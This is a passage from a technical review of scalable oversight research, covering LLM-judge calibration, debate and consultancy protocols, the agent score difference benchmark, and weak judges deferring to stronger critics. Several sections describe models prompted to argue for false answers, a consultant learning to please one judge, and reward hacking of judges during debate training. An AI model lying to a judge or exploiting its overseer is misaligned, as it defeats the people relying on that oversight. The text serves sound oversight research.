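Suppose a judge accepts 76% of 10,000 unlabeled answers. In a separate set of 100 labeled answers, it accepts 76, while 80 are actually correct. The estimated accuracy is then 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80. The correction of 0.04 comes from only 100 answers, so it is imprecise no matter how many unlabeled answers the judge evaluates.

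Dorner and colleagues combine this estimate with the plain average of the labels, weighting the two to get the smallest error. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, n labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Suppose the judge in the example accepts 85% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, as often as the model it evaluates. Its ρ² is 0.18, so 100 labels with the judge are worth about 122 without it. No other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts unless it also uses the content of the questions.

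Under the main theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels. To see why, suppose a model gets 99 of 100 answers right and the judge makes one mistake in 100 verdicts. At best, the judge rejects the one wrong answer and one correct answer, so half of its rejections are errors.

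Log-probability scores help a little more than verdicts. Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit for them, but only for their own estimator and only if the recalibrated scores are no more accurate than the model being evaluated. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B as a judge on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, normalizing its token probabilities over the four answer letters. For every model it evaluated, these scores reduced the number of labels needed by a larger factor than its single choices did. The factor was still below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better at the exam than the judge, and slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

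Calibrated scores must at least have the right average. Checking this for a new proposer is the problem that Dorner and colleagues studied, and their limit means that a weak judge can't replace more than half of the labels needed for the check. The limit concerns a model's average accuracy, not the calibration of individual scores. It doesn't apply if judging an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be right more often than the model it evaluates.

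Larger savings require assuming that a correction fitted to one chatbot's responses also works for others, which the theorem doesn't assume. Landesberg and Narayan reported 14 times lower costs when they compared five chatbots this way, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5's ratings as labels. They fitted the correction to labeled responses from one chatbot and reused it for the other four. The corrected scores had the right average for three of these, including one running a larger model. The fourth gave deliberately unhelpful responses, and its corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. Detecting such errors also requires labels, and they recommend 50 to 200 for each new chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the proposer changes throughout training and calibration can be lost, so checking only at the start isn't enough.

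## A fine-tuned debate judge whose token probabilities became the reward

Unlike rescaling, which adjusts a judge's scores after the fact, fine-tuning the judge on people's verdicts changes the probabilities themselves. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned a debate judge this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then used its scores to train the debaters. This is an early result, and the models are now old.

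The debaters, both copies of Llama 3 8B, argued about multiple-choice questions on short stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had marked as the best distractor. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the question and the speeches, not the story. Labels in the speeches showed whether each quotation came from the story.

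The judge had less information than the debater, but it wasn't the less capable model. When Arnesen and colleagues let an early version of the debater choose which of the two answers to defend, it chose the correct one 66% of the time, even though it could read the story. The judge, which saw only the debates, was right 77% of the time. The results may therefore not apply to a judge that has all the information but can't follow the reasoning. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller tested a less capable judge in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024). They fine-tuned it on 500 debates labeled with the correct answers, and Arnesen and colleagues cite their result as preliminary evidence that debate can work with a less capable judge.

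### Fine-tuning on human judgments

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was a badly calibrated judge. The probabilities it wrote out were overconfident, and its token probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. It also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was defending the correct answer in only half of the cases. Even if the judge had accepted every correct answer, it must also have accepted 44% of the wrong ones. Training a consultant against this judge would have put little pressure on the consultant to find better arguments.

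Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from two earlier studies, in which the speakers were people or GPT-4-Turbo. Each label combined the original human judge's verdict with that judge's confidence, from 50% to 100%, as in "Debater_A | 91%".

The researchers could therefore read the judge's confidence from the percentage it wrote or from the token probabilities it gave to the two debaters' names. The token probabilities were better calibrated than the written percentages, the opposite of what Landesberg found. Arnesen and colleagues show the judge's calibration in a chart and describe it as near-ideal, but their text gives no ECE or Brier score to compare with other judges.

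The judge may have learned different things from the two parts of the label, the verdict and the stated confidence. Suppose people chose A in 70 of 100 similar debates and usually wrote 90% next to their verdict. Fine-tuning penalizes the judge by the log score on each token, so the judge does best by giving A's name a probability of 0.70. But it also learns to write "90%", which copies the people's overconfidence. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

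If the explanation is right, the name probabilities estimate how often a person would choose A, not exactly how often A is correct. Roughly 10% of the human verdicts may have been wrong. If those mistakes were random, a judge that had learned the verdicts perfectly would give a probability of only 0.90 to a debater who was certainly right.

More recent support for fine-tuning comes from a different task, predicting whether a user would like or dislike a comment in Luxembourgish. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports that training on the task substantially reduced the calibration error of the token probabilities. Switching from a model with 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion made the predictions more accurate but increased the calibration error.

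### From confidence to a training target

Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned the debater on existing debate speeches, then trained it with a modified version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of texts. Standard DPO takes into account only which text in a pair is better, so it treats judge scores of 0.61 and 0.60 the same as scores of 0.95 and 0.05. The modified version also uses the size of the difference between the scores.

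To create the pairs, the researchers had one debater write two versions of its opening speech, then two versions of its second speech for each opening. This gave the judge four complete debates to score. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side across the debates containing the speech.

Suppose the first opening leads to debates in which the judge gives the debater 0.9 and 0.7, and the second opening leads to 0.7 and 0.5. The openings then have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The next step converts the two averages, C1 and C2, into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

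target = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × (C1 − C2)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that turns log-probability differences into judge scores. The constant γ sets how strongly a difference in confidence affects the target, and the researchers set it to 7 for debate. The target for the two openings is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or 0.80. If their scores were 0.61 and 0.60, the target would be 0.52.

The target determines how far training should change the debater. DPO compares the trained model with the model it started from and measures how much the odds of writing the first speech instead of the second have grown. The trained model matches the target when

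β × log(growth in the odds) = γ × (C1 − C2)

The constant β, which keeps the model close to its starting point, was 0.5. For the two openings, the logarithm must be 7 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 2.8, so the odds should grow by a factor of about 16. For scores of 0.61 and 0.60, they should grow by a factor of only 1.15. Standard DPO sets no such limit and keeps pushing the odds up for both pairs. (The researchers also added a small term that favors the better speech, which this calculation leaves out.)

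Each debate produced three pairs, one of opening speeches and two of second speeches. With two debates on each of 1,252 questions, there were 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training. The rewards did not depend on the answer key, so a debater defending a wrong answer got a high reward if the judge found it convincing.

### The score, its logarithm and its log-odds

The researchers tested three rewards based on the judge's confidence: the plain score *s*, its logarithm log(*s*), and its log-odds log(*s* / (1 − *s*)). They trained one debater on each for a single round. The debaters trained on the logarithm and the log-odds won 79% and 76% of their debates against the model before DPO, and 67% and 71% against a model trained with standard DPO. But they won only 41% and 42% against the debater trained on the plain score, so the researchers used the plain score from then on.

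The log-odds reward is attractive in theory because, with γ at 1, the target becomes the probability that the first speech wins and the second loses, given that exactly one wins. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 0.73. If there is only one debate to score, the reward is also the judge's own *d*, the difference between its two log-probabilities.

It may have performed worse because the three rewards respond differently to the same change in the score *s*. The slope of a reward, meaning how fast it rises as the score rises, is 1 for the plain score, 1/*s* for the logarithm and 1/(*s*(1 − *s*)) for the log-odds.

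| Judge score | Slope of plain score | Slope of logarithm | Slope of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |

Under the log-odds reward, raising a score from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth about 18 times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. The first change makes no difference to who wins, while the second could decide a close debate. The debater may therefore have learned mostly from small differences between speeches that the judge already found overwhelming or hopeless, and these differences could be noise. (Arnesen and colleagues say that the log-odds reward treats scores of 0.9 and 0.1 like scores of 0.99 and 0.9. This is a slip, since the gaps in log-odds are 4.39 and 2.40.)

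The logarithm is steep only for low scores. Near 1, its slope is almost the same as the plain score's, yet it did no better than the log-odds. If steep slopes made both do worse than the plain score, the harm probably came from debates that the debater was losing badly.

The paper doesn't prove any of this. Arnesen and colleagues describe both defeats as narrow, and they ran only one round of training with each reward. They also chose γ separately for each reward so that the preferred speeches had the same total weight, so only the relative slopes could have mattered. The contest may also have favored the plain score. Two debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides, and the winner was the one with the higher average confidence from the judge, which is the average of the plain scores. One could test the slope explanation by limiting scores to between 0.05 and 0.95 before taking the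 log-odds and checking whether the gap closes.

Later work in other settings raises a similar concern about unbounded rewards. *PowerOPD* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The reward for this is usually the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.001 and the student gives it 0.5, the reward is −6.2, and it falls without limit as the teacher's probability approaches 0. *PowerOPD* replaces the logarithm with a power of the probability, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. A power of 1 gives the plain difference in probabilities, here −0.499, and powers close to 0 behave like the logarithm. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares rewards based on a classifier's probability, and lists the log-odds as unbounded and the plain probability as bounded. Neither paper involves a debate judge, so they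 show only that the problem is plausible.

### What training did to the judge's accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues tested the fully trained debater on 433 new questions. It won 82.5% of its debates against the pre-DPO model. When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained model than with the pre-DPO model (p < 10^-6), even though nobody had rewarded the debaters for helping the judge find the correct answer.

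Consultancy training, by contrast, did not make the judge more accurate, though it raised the share of cases in which the judge accepted the consultant's answer from 36% to about 50%. The judge's accuracy in consultancy averaged 68%. If it stayed at that level throughout training, the judge's acceptance rate rose by roughly 14 percentage points for both correct answers (from 54% to 68%) and wrong ones (from 18% to 32%).

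The initial 36% also suggests that the judge may have been poorly calibrated. The consultant was right half the time, so a calibrated judge's scores should have averaged 0.5. Scores can average 0.5 even if only 36% of them are above it, but Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge was skeptical partly because it had been trained on speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, not Llama. They report the judge's accuracy on the trained debaters, but not whether its scores were still calibrated.

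They also tried two other forms of consultancy to find out why debate worked better. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate consultant for each answer, and the researchers combine the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. The table divides the questions by whether the early debater had chosen the correct answer.

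| Protocol | Judge accuracy, all questions | Debater chose correctly | Debater chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy came from letting the judge consider both sides. Rebuttal seems to have added little, since judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters couldn't respond to each other.

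Training against an opponent did seem to improve the judge's accuracy. A one-turn debate looks exactly like double consultancy to the judge and differs only in how the speakers were trained. During the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant wasn't statistically significant. Judge accuracy also rose slightly with training in one-turn consultancy, but that could easily have been chance.

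After DPO, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. When an untuned GPT-4o judged the same models, its win rates had a correlation with the original judge's of 0.98 across versions of the debater, but only 0.51 across versions of the consultant. This suggests that the consultant had partly learned what appealed to one judge, so its rising scores were a poor guide to how convincing other judges would find its arguments.

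In a talk about this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael cautioned that a more accurate judge doesn't yet mean a more accurate model. The debaters learned to win from whichever side they were given, but weren't trained to give correct answers of their own. By 2026, researchers had begun to combine debate with reinforcement learning to train models to answer correctly (covered in the later section on training a stronger model). Michael also mentioned Kenton and colleagues' disappointing results on questions without an article, where the judge has no verified quotations and must assess the arguments themselves.

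## A benchmark that compares the judge's score for true and false answers

Arnesen and colleagues compared protocols mainly by how often the judge was right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure because a judge can be accurate without overseeing anything.

If a model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it, the judge is right as often as the model. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and few protocols with a weak judge could beat that accuracy. But this judge would accept any answer, so it would not protect against a model that started to lie.

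Consultancy already offered a partial remedy. Experiments with human debaters introduced it as a baseline, as Julian Michael described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant is right only 50% of the time. Sudhir and colleagues object, as Kenton and colleagues had also noted, that this baseline is too easy to beat, because the judge always hears the case for the correct answer in a debate but only half the time in consultancy. The unaided judge isn't a fair baseline for accuracy either if the debaters can read an article that the judge can't, because the debate then gives the judge extra information.

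### Agent score difference

The alternative is to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. Sudhir and colleagues call the model under oversight the agent, and run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p_true is the judge's score for that answer afterwards. In the other run it argues for a false answer, and p_false is the judge's score for the false answer. The agent score difference (ASD) is

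ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

If the judge gives the true answer 0.8 and the false answer 0.6, the ASD is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) = −0.22 − (−0.51) = 0.29. An ASD of 0 means that an agent scores as well by lying as by telling the truth, and a negative ASD means that it scores better by lying.

The two scores don't need to sum to 1 because the judge reads a different argument in each run. After the argument for the true answer, it gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.2 to the false one. After the argument for the false answer, it gives 0.6 to the false answer and 0.4 to the true one. The scores within each run are coherent, unlike those in Li and colleagues' test, where only the wording of the two questions differed. A judge that always gives 1 to the answer the agent argues for has scores of 1 and 1, so its ASD is 0, however accurate it is.

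In a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model, switching the agent to the other side produces the same transcript, so p_false equals 1 − p_true. The ASD is then the log-odds of the true answer, which is the difference *d* from earlier in the report. The same is true of an unaided judge, which reads no argument in either run. Its ASD is a usable baseline because it measures how well an agent would be rewarded for arguing for the truth if the judge kept its own opinion.

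The ASD also compares two answers to the same question, so a judge's ability to tell hard questions from easy ones doesn't improve its result. That ability inflated the overall correlations in Landesberg's tests.

For the experiments, Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values. It treats the two scores as a pair and compares the pair's squared distance from (0, 1), the worst result for the truth, with its squared distance from (1, 0), the best:

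ASD = [p_true² + (1 − p_false)²] − [(1 − p_true)² + p_false²]

All the squares cancel when the brackets are expanded, leaving

ASD = 2 × (p_true − p_false)

This is twice the difference between the two plain scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.4, and the possible values run from −2 to 2. Arnesen and colleagues used a similar difference, without the factor of 2, to train their debaters.

This version is closer to accuracy than the paper suggests. Suppose the agent argues for the true answer half the time, as a consultant does, and the judge's score for the correct answer is 0.8 in one run and 0.4 in the other. The average is 0.6. In general, the average is 0.5 + ASD/4, so the Brier version ranks protocols in the same order as the judge's average score for the correct answer, provided the agent's side is assigned at random. A judge that trusts the agent completely looks good only when the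 agent picks its own side. For the same reason, switching to the Brier version doesn't make consultancy a stronger baseline.

The formula has one ambiguity because it combines scores from separate runs. Computing a Brier penalty for each run and then subtracting would give 2 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.2² = 0.24 for the example, not 0.4. The two methods agree whenever p_true and p_false sum to 1, so the choice doesn't affect the unaided judge or a simultaneous debate between identical models, but it could affect consultancy. The calculations below use the published formula.

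### Scores near 0 and 1

The logarithmic version depends on the ratio of the two scores, and the Brier version on the gap between them. They can disagree badly.

| Score for true answer | Score for false answer | Logarithmic ASD | Brier ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 1.78 |
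| 0.90 | 0.0001 | 9.10 | 1.80 |

Both versions are small when the two scores are near 1, but the logarithmic version is very sensitive to scores near 0. It more than doubles when the score for a false answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, even though 0.01 already indicates confidence that the answer is wrong. If the false answer's token is missing from the interface's list and the program assigns it a floor of 10^-5, a true score of 0.9 gives an ASD of 11.4, about as much as 40 questions with an ASD of 0.29 combined. A protocol's average could then depend mostly on the choice of floor.

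Miscalibration distorts both versions, because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a judge becomes overconfident and its *d* triples for every answer, but it can't tell true answers from false ones any better than before. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.98 and 0.77, which raises the Brier ASD slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43, and lowers the logarithmic one from 0.29 to 0.24. But scores of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.77 and 0.23, which raises the Brier ASD from 0.40 to 1.09.

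If the scores saturate completely, 0.8 and 0.6 both become 1 and the ASD falls to 0, while 0.6 and 0.4 become 1 and 0 and the Brier ASD reaches its maximum of 2. Saturation therefore hides a preference for the truth when both scores are on the same side of 0.5 and exaggerates it when they are on opposite sides. Reading a debate might make a judge's scores more extreme than answering alone would, which could distort comparisons between protocols. The judge's own Brier score is a useful check because it penalizes overconfidence.

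### The experiment

Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 GSM8K problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge had no calculator. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong solution to each problem. They asked for conceptual mistakes, such as confusing "more" with "less", because an agent with a calculator would be unlikely to add two numbers wrongly.

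The benchmark compared four kinds of protocol. Debates and consultancies each had two or four turns. Debaters wrote simultaneously or one after the other, while in consultancies either the consultant or the judge's side spoke first. In the Propaganda protocol, the judge read a single argument and couldn't ask questions. This setup is a simplified model of training on human feedback. The unaided judge read only the question and the two possible answers.

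The judge was prompted to answer with only the symbol of its chosen option, and the paper doesn't explain how it converts this answer to a probability. It probably normalizes the token probabilities of the two symbols. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes how its API returns the log-probabilities this would require.

The published averages show that the judge's scores weren't all 0 or 1. The unaided judge's ASD of 1.235 means that it gave the correct answer an average score of 0.81. If every score had been 0 or 1, the judge's Brier score would have been 0.19, but it was 0.12. Using token probabilities would explain the lower Brier score, but so would counting repeated verdicts or averaging over both orders of the options.

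The ranges in the table cover the four versions of debate and of consultancy. The third column is calculated from the formula above. The paper adds the squared errors for both answers, so its Brier scores are halved here to match the usual definition.

| Protocol | Brier ASD | Average score for correct answer, sides assigned at random | Judge's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
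| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Single argument | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.31 |

Debate did best on every measure, and neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a clear difference. Its lead over the unaided judge was modest, at 0.13 to 0.19 in ASD. With 100 questions, the unaided judge's ASD has a standard error of about 0.11. The comparison is more precise than that standard error suggests because both methods were tested on the same questions, but a different set of 100 questions could still give a noticeably different lead.

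The same researchers had found less benefit from debate a year earlier. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) measured accuracy on GSM8K with four judges and seven debaters. Debate didn't consistently beat the unaided judge, and it beat consultancy only slightly. The new measure can't explain why debate later beat the unaided judge, because the ASD is a rescaling of the judge's score in both cases. The later result may instead be due to the newer debaters, which were mostly stronger and some of which had calculators, or to the single judge, which might have been unusually good at following debates.

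Compared with the unaided judge, reading a single argument didn't widen the gap between the judge's scores for true and false answers, and it made the judge's Brier score worse. The Brier score was even worse with consultancy, at above 0.25, which is what the judge would have got by answering 0.5 every time.

Part of this bad result depends on an assumption about how often an agent that wants a high score would argue for each side, which is used to weight the Brier scores. The agent is assumed to argue for the true answer 80% of the time with an ASD of 1.4, but only 59% of the time with an ASD of 0.35. The weighted score therefore penalizes consultancy both for leaving the judge easy to mislead and for giving the agent more reason to mislead it.

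Sudhir and colleagues attribute the gap to the conversation because they think a consultant who can reply to questions has more chances to manipulate the judge. This is plausible, but the two agents also got different prompts. The agent in the single-argument protocol got the debate prompt, so it was told that an opponent would argue for the other answer. The consultant was told that its only goal was to convince the judge, and that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct. Giving both agents the same prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the conversation.

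They also found that the ASD was higher for more persuasive debaters, which would be good news if it continued as models improved. But each trend is based on only five agent setups. The persuasiveness measure is also partly calculated from the ASD, through the same weights, which could account for some of the relationship.

### Simulated lies and later studies

The experiment prompts a mostly truthful model to argue for a false answer. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all their results depend on such models imitating dishonesty reasonably well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that a model may argue badly for an answer it wouldn't have chosen, especially after training that rewards truthful answers. In that case p_false is too low and the ASD makes the protocol look safer than it is. A model that lied without being prompted to could also choose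 the false answer the judge was most likely to believe, instead of defending one that another model had written.

A positive ASD before training does not guarantee that the judge will keep scoring true answers above false ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports encouraging results with a weaker judge, but its discussion of limitations describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless the debaters are restricted. Researchers would therefore have to measure the ASD again as the agent learns.

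A good average can also hide questions on which the false answer scores higher than the true one, and an agent that always seeks the higher score will lie on those questions. The published figures for the unaided judge imply that it preferred the wrong answer on at least 5 of the 100 problems. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work examine the worst cases, since one dangerous action that gets past the judge could matter more than many harmless ones.

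Later studies have generally kept accuracy and dealt with complete trust in other ways. Recchia and colleagues describe the ASD but recommend checking whether a protocol beats always accepting the model's answer. They had people answer difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, so people who always accepted its answer would have been 75% accurate. Showing people arguments for both answers didn't help overall, though it improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong. This test uses the answers a model really gives instead of instructed lies, but it depends on how often today's models are right, which the ASD was designed to avoid.

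*When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge* reports macro-F1 because consultancy can make a judge more likely to agree with the proposer, and accuracy can hide whether the judge more often wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers. If 60% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts every answer, its accuracy is 60%. F1 combines the share of a group that the judge identifies with how often it is right when it assigns an answer to that group. It is 0.75 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.375. Macro-F1 therefore reveals complete trust without a second run in which the agent has to lie. Unlike the ASD, it counts only verdicts, so it can't show when a judge accepts both answers but is less sure of the false one.

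## How a weak judge's belief changes when it hears a critic

Sudhir and colleagues told their agents which answer to argue for, so the side an agent took gave no information about which answer was correct. When a critic decides for itself whether to object, its objection is itself evidence about whether the answer is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests how much such a critic helps a judge.

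In the protocol, a proposer writes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or objects and gives its reasons. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge from the same model family decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. The judges were weaker at the tasks. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

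Earlier experiments left it unclear whether debate helps a judge that can already see everything. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text the judges couldn't read. The advantage shrank when the judges could read the text, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) got mixed results when no text was hidden. Elasky and colleagues' judges see the whole problem and solution, so the critic can only help by pointing out something they missed.

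These judges each wrote an evaluation, then a verdict with a stated confidence between 0.50 and 1, rather than producing log-probability scores. The main results count only the verdicts, which show which side of 0.5 a judge is on. The results therefore apply to the question of when a critic moves a judge to the correct side, but they don't show whether the judge's scores would be calibrated afterwards.

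### What an objection should do to a score

The published counts make it possible to calculate how far a score should move. On programming problems, the larger Qwen critic (122 billion parameters) objected to 73% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones. About 74% of all solutions were correct, so a judge that knows nothing else should start with a score of 0.74, or a *d* of 1.03. If the critic objects, the judge should add the logarithm of the ratio of the objection rate for correct solutions to the rate for wrong ones, which is −2.73. This lowers *d* to −1.70, a score of 0.15. If the critic agrees instead, the score should rise to 0.91.

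The smaller Qwen critic (35 billion parameters) objected to 63% of wrong solutions and 16% of correct ones. An objection from it should therefore lower the judge's score only from 0.65 to 0.33.

A judge can therefore be right to defer to a critic. If it can't follow the code, it should reject almost any answer the larger critic objects to. But its score then contains no information beyond the critic's stance, and it will repeat the critic's errors. A judge with some evidence of its own should combine that evidence with the critic's stance. It should change its belief less if it and the critic tend to make the same mistakes, as models from one family may.

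### The eight pairings

Elasky and colleagues published results for five pairings in May 2026, on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles. They added three pairings on mathematics in June. The table gives the judge's macro-F1. "Solution alone" means the judge saw no arguments, and "critic's opening" means it saw only the solution and the critic's first response.

| Subject | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
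|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
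| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in five pairings: both pairings on logic, the larger Qwen models on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. There was no clear difference between debate and consultancy in the other three.

On mathematics, the measured benefit of debate depends heavily on the baseline, because all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defense than after reading the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge's improvement from 0.682 to 0.746 only brought it back to about its score without any arguments. Debate clearly improved on judging the solution alone in at most four pairings.

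Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing accepted about 61% of wrong solutions in consultancy and 33% in debate, and it accepted about 95% of correct solutions in both. Opus 4.5 was an exception because it tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critic's opening raised Opus's acceptance of correct solutions by 33 percentage points and of wrong ones by 9.

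Nearly all of the debate's effect on the judge's verdicts came from the critic's opening. On the three pairings that improved on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict after the opening as after the full debate for 94% to 99% of solutions. For the smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, the later speeches changed 104 code verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not improve macro-F1.

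A second consultant did not help the judge as much as a critic did. When two independent consultants each defended their own solution, macro-F1 on code rose by 0.02 for the larger Qwen pairing, a gain that could be chance, and fell by 0.06 for the smaller pairing.

The size of the improvement also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and look for a failing case. Removing these instructions raised the larger Qwen pairing's consultancy result on code from 0.692 to 0.774 and cut debate's lead from 14 points to 7. With Qwen3.5 122B as the judge and the original prompt, the lead was only 3 points, because the stronger judge needed less help. For gpt-oss, the simpler prompt made the judge worse, partly because the judge produced more malformed verdicts.

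Mistakes in the answer key can distort all of these comparisons. Elasky and colleagues' earlier experiments used BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and the judge accepted wrong solutions 90% of the time in debate and 30% of the time when it saw the solution alone. They traced the difference to faulty tests, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. A related problem occurs in mathematics because the key records only the final answer. In one trial debate, the proposer got the right number but assumed the crucial step, and the critic accepted it. A judge that rejected this solution for good reasons would have been marked wrong.

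### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. On code, the larger Qwen critic had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for its unaided judge. The smaller Qwen critic and its judge were almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.73, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge. In every pairing, the model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

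The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's arguments instead of just summarizing them. Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the code with a new input. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. For the judges that benefited from debate on code and logic, the rate stayed above 90% whenever there was a critic.

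No person checked Claude's labels, and each percentage has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, though the drop for gpt-oss is much larger than that. A bigger problem is that both conditions held in three of the original five pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either condition would be enough on its own.

In one debate about a small program for a grid puzzle, the gpt-oss judge failed to check the critic's objection. The program was wrong for an input of 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge then wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. A log-probability score taken after that table would probably also have been close to 1.

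### Evidence that judges defer

The results suggest that judges don't reliably check arguments for themselves, because they often fail to notice when the critic is wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.903 when the critic was right and 0.564 when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466, and for the smaller one from 0.775 to 0.522. Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, which the judge mostly endorses.

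Recall fell furthest for the judge in the larger Qwen pairing, but this does not necessarily mean that it deferred most. Elasky and colleagues warn against such comparisons because of a selection effect, in which a better critic makes fewer mistakes and the ones it does make are probably on harder questions.

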